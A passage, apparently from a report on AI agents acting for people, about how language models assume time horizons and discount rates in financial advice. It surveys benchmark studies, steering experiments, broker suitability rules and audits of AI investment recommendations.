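Both problems affect questions about a time horizon. A principal who has signed a contract to buy a house can give the date, but pressing one who might buy "at some point" for a number will produce an answer that the agent shouldn't trust. The agent could help more by showing what the fund and the account would each hold after two years and after thirty, in a bad case as well as on average, since a one-sided example could sway the choice. It may also have to explain that a pension locks the money away.

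Other preferences appear only when an option prompts them, or turn out to be impossible to satisfy. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes both kinds in its simulated shopping tasks, along with preferences the user will compromise on. If a principal wants a guaranteed 7 per cent and the money back in two years, neither the fund nor the account offers both. The agent should say so and ask which of the two they would give up. If the principal remains undecided, the agent cannot learn a date by asking more questions, and should keep the money accessible until they decide.

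### Acting on a stated assumption

An agent can act without asking and tell the principal what it assumed. ClarifyAgent does a simple version of this when it begins an answer with "If you mean X". The agent could leave the $20,000 in the savings account, report that it assumed a house purchase within two years, and say that it will buy the fund if the money is for retirement. A principal who agrees doesn't have to do anything. If the agent made the same choice without stating its assumption, the principal would have no reason to object until the loss appeared.

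The agent's report should state the time horizon it assumed as well as the investment it chose. A principal who sees only "savings account" may reply that this looks wrong without saying why, but one who also sees "needed within two years" can correct the date. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 planning sessions. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to fix it. A language model playing the same part left the fact out only 7 per cent of the time, so tests with simulated users can overstate how informative people's corrections are.

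Asking is sometimes better than acting on a stated assumption. Suppose the principal has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a mistake and correcting it for $100. With the $20,000 at stake, acting on the best guess then loses about $234 on average, so a quick question is still better. With $200 at stake, the average loss is about $2 if the cost of a correction shrinks in proportion, so stating the assumption in a line of the monthly statement is enough. A stated assumption also works when the principal has refused to answer or can't be reached when the agent has to act.

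When the agent acts on an assumption, it should choose an action the principal can undo. Keeping the $20,000 in the account for a month costs a retirement saver about $50 in expected growth, and they can still buy the fund afterwards. Putting it into a pension could leave a house buyer without a deposit. But the lost growth adds up if nobody returns to the decision, and a principal who doesn't reply may never have read the message. The agent should therefore set a date to raise the question again and keep the assumption marked as unconfirmed until the principal replies.

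## The horizon language models assume when none is stated

An agent has to weigh sooner outcomes against later ones even when the principal doesn't mention time. If it neither asks about the horizon nor says which one it assumed, it is acting on a silent assumption. Such assumptions probably affect many people already. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that around half of respondents, in its own survey and in industry surveys, use language models for personal financial advice.

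### $100 now or more later

Researchers can measure how patient a model is by default by having it choose between sooner and later money, then calculating the interest rate its choices imply. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) did this in *EconEvals* with 16 models between December 2024 and January 2026. They told each model that it was "making a choice for a user" between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the five-year delay, the larger sum ranged from $111 to $250 in one-dollar steps. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials, for a total of 4,800 answers per model.

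A user with an annual rate r, compounded continuously, is indifferent between $100 now and 100 × e^(rT) dollars after T years. A perfectly consistent model would refuse every sum below that threshold and accept every sum above it. Real models answer inconsistently near the threshold, so the researchers tried every rate from 0 to 20 per cent in steps of 0.1 and measured the average gap between how often the model accepted each sum and how often a perfectly consistent model would have. The rate with the smallest gap is the model's implied annual rate. One minus that gap is its reliability score, which is 1 for perfect consistency and 0.5 for a model that picks at random.

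The table gives the results from Fish and colleagues, in per cent a year, from the most to the least patient model.

| Model | All delays | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.98 |
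| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.90 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 0.82 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 0.91 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 0.87 |
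| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4 | 12.4 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 0.75 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 8.5 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3 | 24.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 0.80 |

These differences are large enough to change what a user gets. At 3.8 per cent, $100 now is worth about $121 in five years, and at 11.4 per cent about $177. If someone offers the user either $100 now or $150 in five years, GPT-5 mini will choose the $150 on the user's behalf and Claude 3.5 Sonnet will choose the $100.

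The overall rates understate how often models disagree about this offer. Waiting five years for $150 earns 8.1 per cent a year. Only two of the 16 models have an overall rate above that, but five have a five-year rate above it. One of the five is Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which would usually refuse the $150, while Claude 4.5 Opus would usually accept it. A company that switched its assistant between the two would change the horizon assumed for users who don't state one, probably without anyone noticing.

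The models can apply the user's interest rate when the prompt states it, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the differences. In a second experiment, the prompt added that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular rate, and the researchers chose sums close to the threshold to make the question hard. The 15 models they tested this way chose correctly 94 to 100 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the least patient by default, scored 97 per cent.

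The defaults also hold steady when the user's name changes, a detail that shouldn't matter. Fish and colleagues gave six of the models 36 versions of the one-year questions, each with a different name for the user. The model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in implied rates, and the name had no significant effect overall. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was a small exception, applying an average rate of 13.0 per cent for names that Americans associate with women and 12.3 per cent for names they associate with men, a difference of about 80 cents on $100 over a year.

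### Why the rate may not measure patience

The prompt told each model to choose an option, so the test can't show whether the model would otherwise have asked the user a question. In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the user might need cash for an emergency, that the payer might default, and that $5 wasn't worth the trouble of keeping track of the payment. It added that it was choosing "in the absence of knowledge regarding your specific financial cushion", which suggests that it could have asked the user about that cushion.

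The same answer helps explain why nine of the 16 models had their highest rate at one month. A fixed charge for having to wait at all, which can inflate people's rates too, raises the rate most over a short delay. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rates imply a premium of $2.09 for a one-month wait. At its five-year rate of 9 per cent, the premium would be only 75 cents, which leaves $1.34 for the fixed charge. But the same calculation leaves $1.80 at six months and $3.33 at a year, so a fixed charge can't be the whole explanation. Fish and colleagues mention hyperbolic discounting as an alternative explanation that other researchers have proposed.

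A rate of 4 or 5 per cent may reflect the market interest rate rather than any view about the user's patience. Fisher argued that the market rate is the right one to use for anyone who can borrow and lend freely. GPT-5's rate stays between 4.7 and 5.4 per cent at every delay, as it would if the model were comparing each offer with a savings account. The prompt doesn't mention what the user could earn elsewhere, so the data fit both explanations. A researcher could test between them by adding to the prompt that the user's savings earn 1 per cent. If the model then accepted $110 in five years, which it would otherwise have refused, it would be following the market rate.

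The market rate is a sensible default for a user with savings, but not for one with credit card debt at 20 per cent, who should take the $100 and pay off part of the debt.

### The default investor has decades

An agent also has to assume when its principal will need the money, which can't be inferred from an interest rate. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three models a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab uses with its customers. Two of its seven questions ask how long the person will invest for and over how many years they will then spend the money. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024. The researchers told each model only "Suppose you are an individual investor" and had it complete the questionnaire 100 times.

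The models chose an investment period of more than five years in 293 of the 300 completed questionnaires. GPT-4o completed the other seven, choosing three to five years in six and less than three years in one. If these models made the same assumption about a client, the $20,000 that the person in the first example handed over for a house deposit would probably end up in the share fund. The agent might seem careful because it had completed a risk questionnaire, even though it had made up the answers.

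Cho and colleagues then added a detail about the investor to see how the answers changed. They combined the two time questions into a score, where a higher number means a longer horizon. All three models gave investors in their fifties a shorter horizon than investors in their twenties, which is reasonable. Other details had less sensible effects:

| Investor in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
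|---|---|---|---|
| No detail | 16.9 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| In their 20s | 18.0 | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| In their 50s | 12.8 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Risk-averse | 12.3 | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| Risk-seeking | 17.8 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| Below-average wealth | 10.0 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| Above-average wealth | 17.9 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o gave risk-averse investors a much shorter horizon than risk-seeking ones, Gemini did the opposite, and Llama hardly distinguished them. A person's attitude to risk doesn't determine when they will need their money, so GPT-4o and Gemini had no good basis for these differences. GPT-4o also gave poorer investors a short horizon. Many of them may need their savings sooner, but not a low earner whose pension is locked until retirement.

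The models in this study answered as if they were the investor. They might assume a different horizon for a client, and newer models might answer differently. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that every model tested also has a measurable attitude to risk when the instruction leaves the trade-off open, and that this attitude shifts with how the prompt presents the options. A model that silently assumes a horizon will therefore usually assume an attitude to risk as well, and the effects can add up. For example, a model that assumes a thirty-year horizon and a willingness to take risks will buy far more shares than one that assumes neither.

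### Wording that shifts the default

A user's name barely affects a model's patience, but other irrelevant wording can affect it a great deal. In September 2026, Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave Kirby's 27 questions to seven models: two Claude models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and three Chinese models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each model answered the questionnaire 30 times in each condition. Because the models may have memorised typical answers, they multiplied all the amounts of money by 1.3 in half of the trials. They also shuffled the order of the questions and options.

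In one condition, the prompt asked the model to think that it was under pressure and to answer honestly. This raised the discount rate k to 2.8 times its usual level. When the same sentence came after the model had already answered the questions once, k rose to 12.6 times its usual level.

A model with a k of 0.002 a day would treat $120 in 100 days as equal to $100 now. For the same $100 and the same delay, the later amount would be $156 at 2.8 times that k and $352 at 12.6 times. Ozer and Nti conclude that the models were responding to cues in the conversation rather than showing a stable trait. Repeating the same questions with a mention of pressure strongly hints that the answers should change.

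The models were answering for themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that they would treat a user's money the same way. If they do, long conversations are a risk. A principal who complains about a stressful week and then asks the agent to look over an offer might get less patient advice than one who asks straight away, although the complaint gives no information about when they need the money.

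Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether instructions could change how patient 12 models were. Each model saw eight choices between up to 20 cents soon and 20 cents in four weeks, and had to name the question at which it would first switch to waiting. The prompt told it to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". The researchers converted the answers to discount factors, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95, and measured how well each model followed the instructions by the difference between its discount factors under the two prompts. A model that followed both perfectly would score 0.33.

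Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini came close. The other ten models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 3, DeepSeek-chat, two Llama 3.1 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 27B and two Qwen3 models. Grok 3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, Llama 3.1 8B's answers were scattered, and GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini also became more patient when asked to act as a finance minister and less patient when asked to imagine living through a disaster. None of the 12 models distinguished between people in Iran, the United States and Europe.

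GPT-4o's failure is odd, because Fish and colleagues found that the same version of the model, from November 2024, followed a stated interest rate 98 per cent of the time. The wording could explain the difference, since "future-oriented" is vague, while "5 per cent a year" determines which option to choose. The answer format may also have mattered. Fish and colleagues asked for an explanation, which gave the model more room to reason, but Mazyaki and colleagues demanded a single number and "NOTHING ELSE". Both of the models that passed can reason before they answer, so this format would have hindered them less.

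The stakes were also tiny. Even the most patient score, 0.95, means giving up a twentieth of the money to avoid a wait of a few weeks, which compounds to at least 95 per cent a year. A test on this scale couldn't distinguish GPT-5 mini from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a model might well treat a cent as negligible. The result is still a warning to developers who put "consider the user's long-term interests" in an agent's instructions and assume it has an effect. A number or a date is easier for the agent to follow and for the developer to check.

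### Models with no consistent discount rate

An implied annual rate describes a model only if its choices are consistent with one another. At a minimum, the model should require more money for a longer wait. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that some models fail even this test. It used sums of up to about $85 and delays of up to 180 days, and estimated the extra payment at which a model would be equally likely to wait or not. For Qwen3-4B, in the mode where it reasons before answering, the extra payment fell as the delay grew, so the model was more likely to wait six months than a week for the same gain.

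Most of the other models tested, from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, showed no orderly pattern either. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required larger amounts to choose longer waits, although it discounted short delays only weakly. Turning its reasoning on or off changed how much larger those amounts had to be. A program could still fit a discount rate to the disorderly models' choices, but that rate wouldn't predict what they chose.

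This is compatible with the results from Fish and colleagues, in which every model required a larger sum for a longer wait. Those were mostly large commercial systems, and their reliability tended to rise with release date, from 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.98 for GPT-5. Tak's team tested mostly small models that people can run on their own computers. A developer who chooses a small model to keep a principal's finances private should therefore check that it has a consistent default before considering whether that default is good.

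Even for models with orderly choices, the measured rate depends on the test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found values of k below 0.005 on Kirby's questionnaire, three to eight times lower than the 0.013 typical of people without an addiction. By this measure, the models are far more patient than humans. But even the lowest value in that range, about 0.0016 a day, implies that a model would take $100 now over anything less than $129 in six months. For the least patient model in the table above, that threshold was only about $106. The two studies used different models, and Kirby's questions involve smaller sums, which make people look less patient too. Either difference could account for the gap.

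In the tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, writing out its reasoning made a small Qwen model more biased towards the present and a larger one more patient. Findings on how models value time are also mixed. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) describes one study in which models valued travel time much as humans do, and another in which they differed in how long they would wait for a financial reward.

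### Finding the horizon inside a model

Researchers can look for a model's time horizon in its internal activity instead of inferring it from its answers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether an answer concerns the near or the distant future. Researchers can then add the pattern the probe relies on to the model's activations, which is called activation steering. If this changes what the model chooses, the pattern affects behaviour and isn't only a by-product.

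Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used both methods on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, as follows:

1. They wrote 500 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. One asks what to consider in planning a project, and the answers are "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years".
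2. They fed 400 of the questions to the model with each answer in turn and recorded the activations.
3. They subtracted the average for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones. The result is a direction in the space of activations that points from short-term to long-term.
4. They added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model answered new questions, or subtracted it.

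Used as a probe, the direction correctly classified 96 per cent of the answers to the 100 remaining questions. On another 300 questions that avoided explicit time words, it was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One of those questions asks whether the first step after a system fails should be to contain the damage or to redesign the system.

Steering changed the model's advice about money, even though decisions about money had not been used to find the direction. Writing as a user, the researchers asked the model whether to take one sum now or another later, with delays from an hour to ten years. Without steering, the later sum had to be about 2.7 times the immediate one, on average, before the model recommended waiting. Strong steering towards the short term raised this to 8.3 times, and strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.1. The effect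 was largest at ten years. At that delay, the model steered towards the short term always recommended the immediate money, even when the later sum was 100 times as much, while the model steered towards the long term recommended waiting for less than 1.8 times as much. Adding a random pattern of the same strength had smaller effects, in no consistent direction.

It is less clear that the direction represents only a time horizon. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more concrete and reactive. When they had the steered model plan multi-day trips, moderate steering towards the long term helped it satisfy more common-sense requirements, and steering towards the short term made it do worse. Planning a trip well takes planning depth rather than patience, so the direction seems to mix the two. The strongest steering added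 a change between a third and two-thirds as large as the activations themselves, and it made the trip plans worse in both directions.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied where a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, represents this information. Four methods, including probes and swapping activations between prompts, pointed to the upper half of the network. The model arranged stated horizons there in order, from seconds to centuries. In the few tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, this ordering became a binary preference for the sooner or the later option.

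When a prompt stated no horizon, the model's activations at the end of the user's message were separate from those for prompts that stated one. By the start of the reply, the activations for prompts without a horizon had moved in among the others. The model may therefore fill in a horizon before it writes a word, although the experiment doesn't show that it uses that horizon to make its choice.

The model has this information but doesn't always use it well. In the test of investment deadlines, the same model chose an option that would arrive too late about half of the time. Steering was also less precise than one might hope. At the best setting, it raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, but slightly stronger steering degraded the text. Steering worked best several layers below the one where the probe was most accurate.

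Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor these representations while a model runs and intervene if they drift. Monitoring could eventually reveal an assumption that the model doesn't mention in its answer. For now, both monitoring and intervening require access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. No one has calibrated a steering strength to a date such as "two years from now", so a principal who knows the date can control the horizon more exactly by stating it in the prompt.

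### How people choose for someone else

People who choose on someone else's behalf also have to assume a horizon, and it differs from the one they use for themselves. Ziegler and Tunney (2012), in *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are on the Family Tree*, asked people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, both for themselves and for relatives, friends and strangers. Participants discounted the later sum most steeply when choosing for themselves, and less steeply the more distant the other person was.

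In *What is for me is not for you*, Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2011) also found that people were more patient when choosing for others, and used brain scans to investigate why. Brain regions associated with reward were more active when one of the options was immediate, but only if the participant would receive the money. This suggests that people choose more patiently for others because they don't feel the temptation themselves.

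A proxy's extra patience can help a principal who is tempted to take money now and will regret it, but it can harm one who needs the money now to pay rent. The proxy may overlook that need because it doesn't feel it. A language model could make the same mistake, since it doesn't feel the need either and can look several times more patient than people on Kirby's questionnaire.

The existing tests don't show whether models also choose differently for others than for themselves. Fish and colleagues had models choose for a user, Mráz and Shenk had them advise one, Cho and colleagues had them imagine being an investor, and Ozer and Nti asked for their own answers. None of the four studies gave a model the same choices both for itself and for someone else. Until someone does, a developer who wants to know how an agent will treat a principal's money should test it with prompts that say whose money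 it is.

Users may not think to check what time horizon a model has assumed. Fish and colleagues warn that when a request is ambiguous, a model may fall back on its own tendencies while the user assumes it is acting on theirs. They cite a laboratory experiment by Kevin He, Ran Shorrer and Mengjia Xia as evidence. Someone who expects the agent to choose as they would has little reason to mention that they need the money in two years.

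## Investment and saving advice

In the United States, a broker must make a reasonable effort to learn a customer's investment time horizon before recommending an investment. It is one of nine facts about the customer listed in Rule 2111 of FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers. Another is liquidity needs, meaning how quickly the customer may have to turn investments into cash. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has governed brokers' recommendations to ordinary customers instead, and it uses the same list.

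FINRA's guidance describes the time horizon as the months, years or decades that a customer expects to invest to reach a particular goal. This is roughly the time until the customer needs the money. The rule's list of customer information doesn't include time preference, so a broker can comply without learning how patient the customer is.

The suitability rules in MiFID II, a body of European law, require a firm to find out, where relevant, how long the client wants to hold the investment and what it is for. A firm that doesn't obtain the information it needs to judge suitability may not make a recommendation, so an adviser who silently assumes a relevant horizon breaks the rules. Using software for the assessment doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility.

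Robo-advisers registered with the SEC owe clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest, just as human advisers do. Because many of them have only the information a client enters in an online form, SEC staff told them in February 2017 guidance to consider whether their questions gather enough information and whether the program follows up on inconsistent answers. For example, if a client asks for maximum growth but plans to withdraw everything next year, the adviser should ask another question before recommending a portfolio.

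A bank that builds a language model into its advisory service keeps these duties, but the company behind a general-purpose chatbot has them only if it counts as an adviser itself. US law defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, and it exempts publishers whose advice isn't tailored to individual readers. A reply to someone who has just given their age, savings and goal is much more personal than a newsletter, and an agent that also places the trades looks even less like a publisher, though a chatbot company could argue that it sells a general tool.

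### How a questionnaire turns a horizon into a portfolio

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (Agliata and Hasso, 2026) describes how a typical robo-adviser asks about risk tolerance, time horizon, goals and tax in a web form, then uses a fixed formula to turn the answers into a portfolio. The simplified scheme below uses invented point values and two questions about time like those in the Schwab questionnaire that Cho and colleagues gave to language models.

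The first question gives 0 points if withdrawals start within three years, 2 for three to five years, 5 for six to ten, and 8 for longer. The second gives 0 points if the client will spend the money in under two years, 1 for two to five years, 3 for six to ten, and 6 for longer. The total caps the client's holding in shares at zero for up to 2 points, 30 per cent for up to 5, 60 per cent for up to 9, and 90 per cent above that. A low risk tolerance can lower this cap, but a high one can't raise it.

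| Client | Withdrawals start | Spending lasts | Points | Most in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House buyer | In 2 years | Under 2 years | 0 | 0% |
| Worker about to retire | In 2 years | 25 years | 6 | 60% |
| Young retirement saver | In 30 years | 25 years | 14 | 90% |

Without the second question, the house buyer and the worker about to retire would get the same portfolio. That would be a mistake, because most of the worker's money has to last another decade or more. Relying on a form that records only the years until retirement means assuming that the client needs all the money at retirement, when withdrawals are only beginning.

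The scheme also fails when one client has several goals. Suppose a client has $20,000 for a house in two years and another $20,000 for retirement in thirty, but the form allows only one set of answers. The client might compromise on withdrawals that start in six to ten years and last two to five. That scores 6 points, so up to 60 per cent of the money can go into shares, including $12,000 of the deposit. If shares fell 30 per cent, the deposit would lose $3,600. The retirement money would also hold $6,000 less in shares than it could have. Goals-based investing, which Agliata and Hasso describe as the principle behind current robo-advisers, avoids this by dividing the client's wealth among the goals and giving each one its own horizon and tolerance for falling short.

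A scheme like this is crude, but anyone can see from it how a different horizon would change the portfolio. With a language model, researchers have to find this out by varying the client's profile and comparing the advice it gives.

### Do models use a horizon when the client gives one?

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested this with 1,000 invented clients and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4). The profiles included age, income, savings, debt, dependants, investment experience and risk tolerance. The horizon was given as one of four bands, from "1-5" to "30+" years. The sampling method spread the values evenly and kept the characteristics almost unrelated, so that the effect of each could be measured separately. Each model divided the client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

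The researchers then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the advice from the client's characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction. Ross and Lo call it "heuristic collapse" when advice depends almost entirely on one or two characteristics. The table shows the strongest predictor for three kinds of investment, and its share of the total contribution, when the models giving the advice had no web search.

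| Investment | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Risk tolerance, 88% | Risk tolerance, 69% | Risk tolerance, 54% | Risk tolerance, 55% |
| Bonds | Risk tolerance, 74% | Risk tolerance, 58% | Risk tolerance, 39% | Risk tolerance, 52% |
| Cash and savings | Risk tolerance, 82% | Risk tolerance, 37% | Risk tolerance, 23% | Liquid assets, 30% |

Ross and Lo summarise the weight of risk tolerance as 57 to 88 per cent, although several of their detailed figures are lower. They say risk tolerance heavily outweighs age and horizon, except in the full GPT-5.4, where the weight was spread more widely. Horizon was not the strongest predictor for any kind of investment in any of the four models, even for cash, where one would expect the date the money is needed to matter most.

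The paper doesn't give the time horizon's own share, but its concentration score, the sum of the squared shares of all the predictors, limits how large that share can be. For GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, the score is 0.780. Risk tolerance has a share of 0.882, which contributes 0.778 when squared, so no other predictor can have a share of more than about 5 per cent.

Ross and Lo consider risk tolerance alone an unsuitable basis for advice because advisers also have to assess a client's capacity for risk. Risk tolerance measures willingness to take risk, while capacity depends on resources, liquidity needs and the time horizon. An adventurous client who needs a deposit in two years is willing to hold shares, but a bad year could leave them short.

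Portfolio theory gives a reason to put little weight on the horizon. Cao, Wu and Xu used a standard formula for a client who only wants more wealth at the end, in which the best share of risky assets depends on the client's attitude to risk and not on the end date. Ross and Lo cite a study of 32 models by Fieberg and colleagues that found the same reliance on risk tolerance and treated it as broadly appropriate. Giving the horizon little weight may therefore be right for a client with no particular sum to reach, but it is wrong for one who must have a certain amount by a certain day. The law makes advisers ask about the horizon because many clients are in that position.

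Making the models search the web before answering didn't reliably help. It reduced GPT-4o's reliance on risk tolerance for cash from 82 to 42 per cent, but only from 88 to 81 per cent for shares. In the three GPT-5.4 models, searching made different clients' portfolios more alike, perhaps because the models kept finding the same currently popular products.

### Why a second audit found that the horizon matters

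Agliata and Hasso, at Bond University in Australia, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. They also used 1,000 invented clients, but each client had a lump sum of $200,000 and a horizon of exactly 5, 15 or 30 years. The models had to recommend one of three portfolios, with 30, 60 or 90 per cent in shares. They ran each model on every client five times, which produced 15,000 recommendations.

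To find out what drove the choices, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each AI model's recommendations, removed one client characteristic at a time, and measured how much worse the fit became. A larger number in the table means the recommendations were harder to predict without that characteristic.

| Characteristic removed | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
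| Risk tolerance | 7,144 | 6,831 | 4,987 |
| Time horizon | 5,493 | 4,594 | 4,533 |
| Goal | 186 | 172 | 186 |
| Income | 154 | 128 | 88 |
| Age | 80 | 43 | 287 |

Here, the time horizon has almost as much influence as risk tolerance, and every other factor has far less. This seems to contradict Ross and Lo, but much of the difference could come from how the two studies measured influence.

Percentages of predictive weight overstate the strongest factor's effect relative to the others, because they are based on variance, which grows with the square of an effect. Suppose that risk tolerance can move a client's equity allocation by 40 percentage points and the horizon can move it by 20, and that both vary equally among clients. Risk tolerance then gets 80 per cent of the weight and the horizon 20 per cent, although the horizon's effect is half as large as that of risk tolerance.

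The Bond University measure has a different bias. It shows how much a characteristic helps to predict a choice, not how far it shifts the client's investments. If a model follows a strict rule, such as giving moderate clients the middle portfolio only when their horizon is at least 15 years, nobody can predict its choices without knowing the horizon. The horizon will therefore score highly even if it never moves a client by more than one portfolio.

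The tasks differed too. A model choosing among three portfolios that vary only in their mix of shares and bonds has little to consider besides risk and time, while a model choosing among 20 products can respond to other details, such as whether the client is saving for a child's education. Ross and Lo's shortest band gave the same label to clients who needed their money in one year and those who needed it in five, which would hide some of the horizon's effect. The Bond University study also used newer models. GPT-5.4 already relied less on risk tolerance than GPT-4o did, so GPT-5.5 may have continued the trend. Running one model through both tests would show which of these explanations matters most.

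Agliata and Hasso also found signs of the shortcut that worries Ross and Lo. In parts of the data, the models always gave the safest portfolio to clients who described themselves as conservative, whatever their horizon. The prompt stated returns of 5.5 per cent a year for the safest portfolio and 7 per cent for the middle one. At those rates, a client who invested $200,000 for thirty years would end up with about $997,000 in the safest portfolio and $1,522,000 in the middle one. Some conservative clients would accept the smaller sum in exchange for less volatility, but an adviser should at least show them both figures.

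All three models relied heavily on the horizon, but they converted it into portfolios differently. Random variation doesn't explain the differences, because each model gave 83 to 92 per cent of clients the same answer all five times, while the three models' usual answers agreed for only 73 per cent of clients. For a single 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, an income of $300,000 and 30 years until retirement, the estimated chance of getting the riskiest portfolio was 4 per cent with GPT-5.5, 17 per cent with Claude and 37 per cent with Gemini.

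The models also used other cues about time, such as age, so stating the horizon in the prompt didn't fully replace their own assumptions. When the same man was 62, still with a 30-year horizon, Claude's chance of recommending the riskiest portfolio fell from 17 to 5 per cent, while Gemini's hardly changed. Agliata and Hasso point out that a stated horizon should already cover most of what age would suggest, although an older client may have fewer years left to use the money.

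The savings goal also affected the advice when the horizon was held fixed. The odds of a riskier portfolio for a house deposit were about a fourteenth of those for retirement with GPT-5.5, a sixth with Gemini and two-thirds with Claude. Some caution is sensible, since a house buyer usually needs a particular sum and a retirement saver can adjust. For education, the odds were again lower than for retirement with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but almost three times as high with Claude. A parent whose child starts university in five years has about as firm a deadline as a house buyer, so Claude's riskier advice for education is hard to justify.

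Neither study separately tests a need as close as the house purchase in the $20,000 case, which is two years away. Ross and Lo's shortest band includes it along with needs up to five years away. The shortest horizon in the Bond University test was five years, and even the safest of its three portfolios had once lost 16 per cent from peak to trough. None of the three would have been right for a client with two years to go, but the models couldn't have said so because the prompt told them not to refuse or send the client elsewhere.

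A developer can check whether an agent ignores a client's time horizon without using statistics. They can give the agent the same client twice, once with a horizon of two years and once with thirty, and compare the advice. Ross and Lo recommend auditing how advice responds to its inputs, because a portfolio that ignores the horizon can look reasonable by itself.

### A lifetime of advice from ordinary prompts

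Both audits gave the models tidy profiles that included a horizon. In *AI Financial Advice*, Taha Choukhmane and colleagues studied what happens when members of the public write the prompts. They asked about 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a language model and then request advice on spending and on investing, and kept the 952 usable sets of prompts. They fed these into a simulation of 1,000 lives, as follows:

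1. Each simulated person starts at age 22 with no savings. Every year, the program picks a prompt by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answers in at most 200 words.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The program draws that year's market returns, pay changes and job losses, and the process repeats until age 89.

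The advice would have improved most people's finances. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had under $10,000 in savings and investments. In the simulation, over 99 per cent of people invested in shares, and nearly everyone had a reserve of more than $10,000 by age 30. The proportion in shares averaged about 65 per cent and fell after age 45, which is generally in line with economic theory.

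But the advice also implied extreme patience. The researchers found that a rational planner with a discount factor of 1.044 a year would save and invest as GPT-5.2 recommended. A factor above 1 means that later spending counts for more than spending now. At 1.044, satisfaction in thirty years counts 3.6 times as much as the same satisfaction today, and hardly anyone would describe their own wishes that way. The factor for Gemini 3 Flash was similar, at 1.054, and a July 2026 revision of *AI Financial Advice* reports a similar result for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

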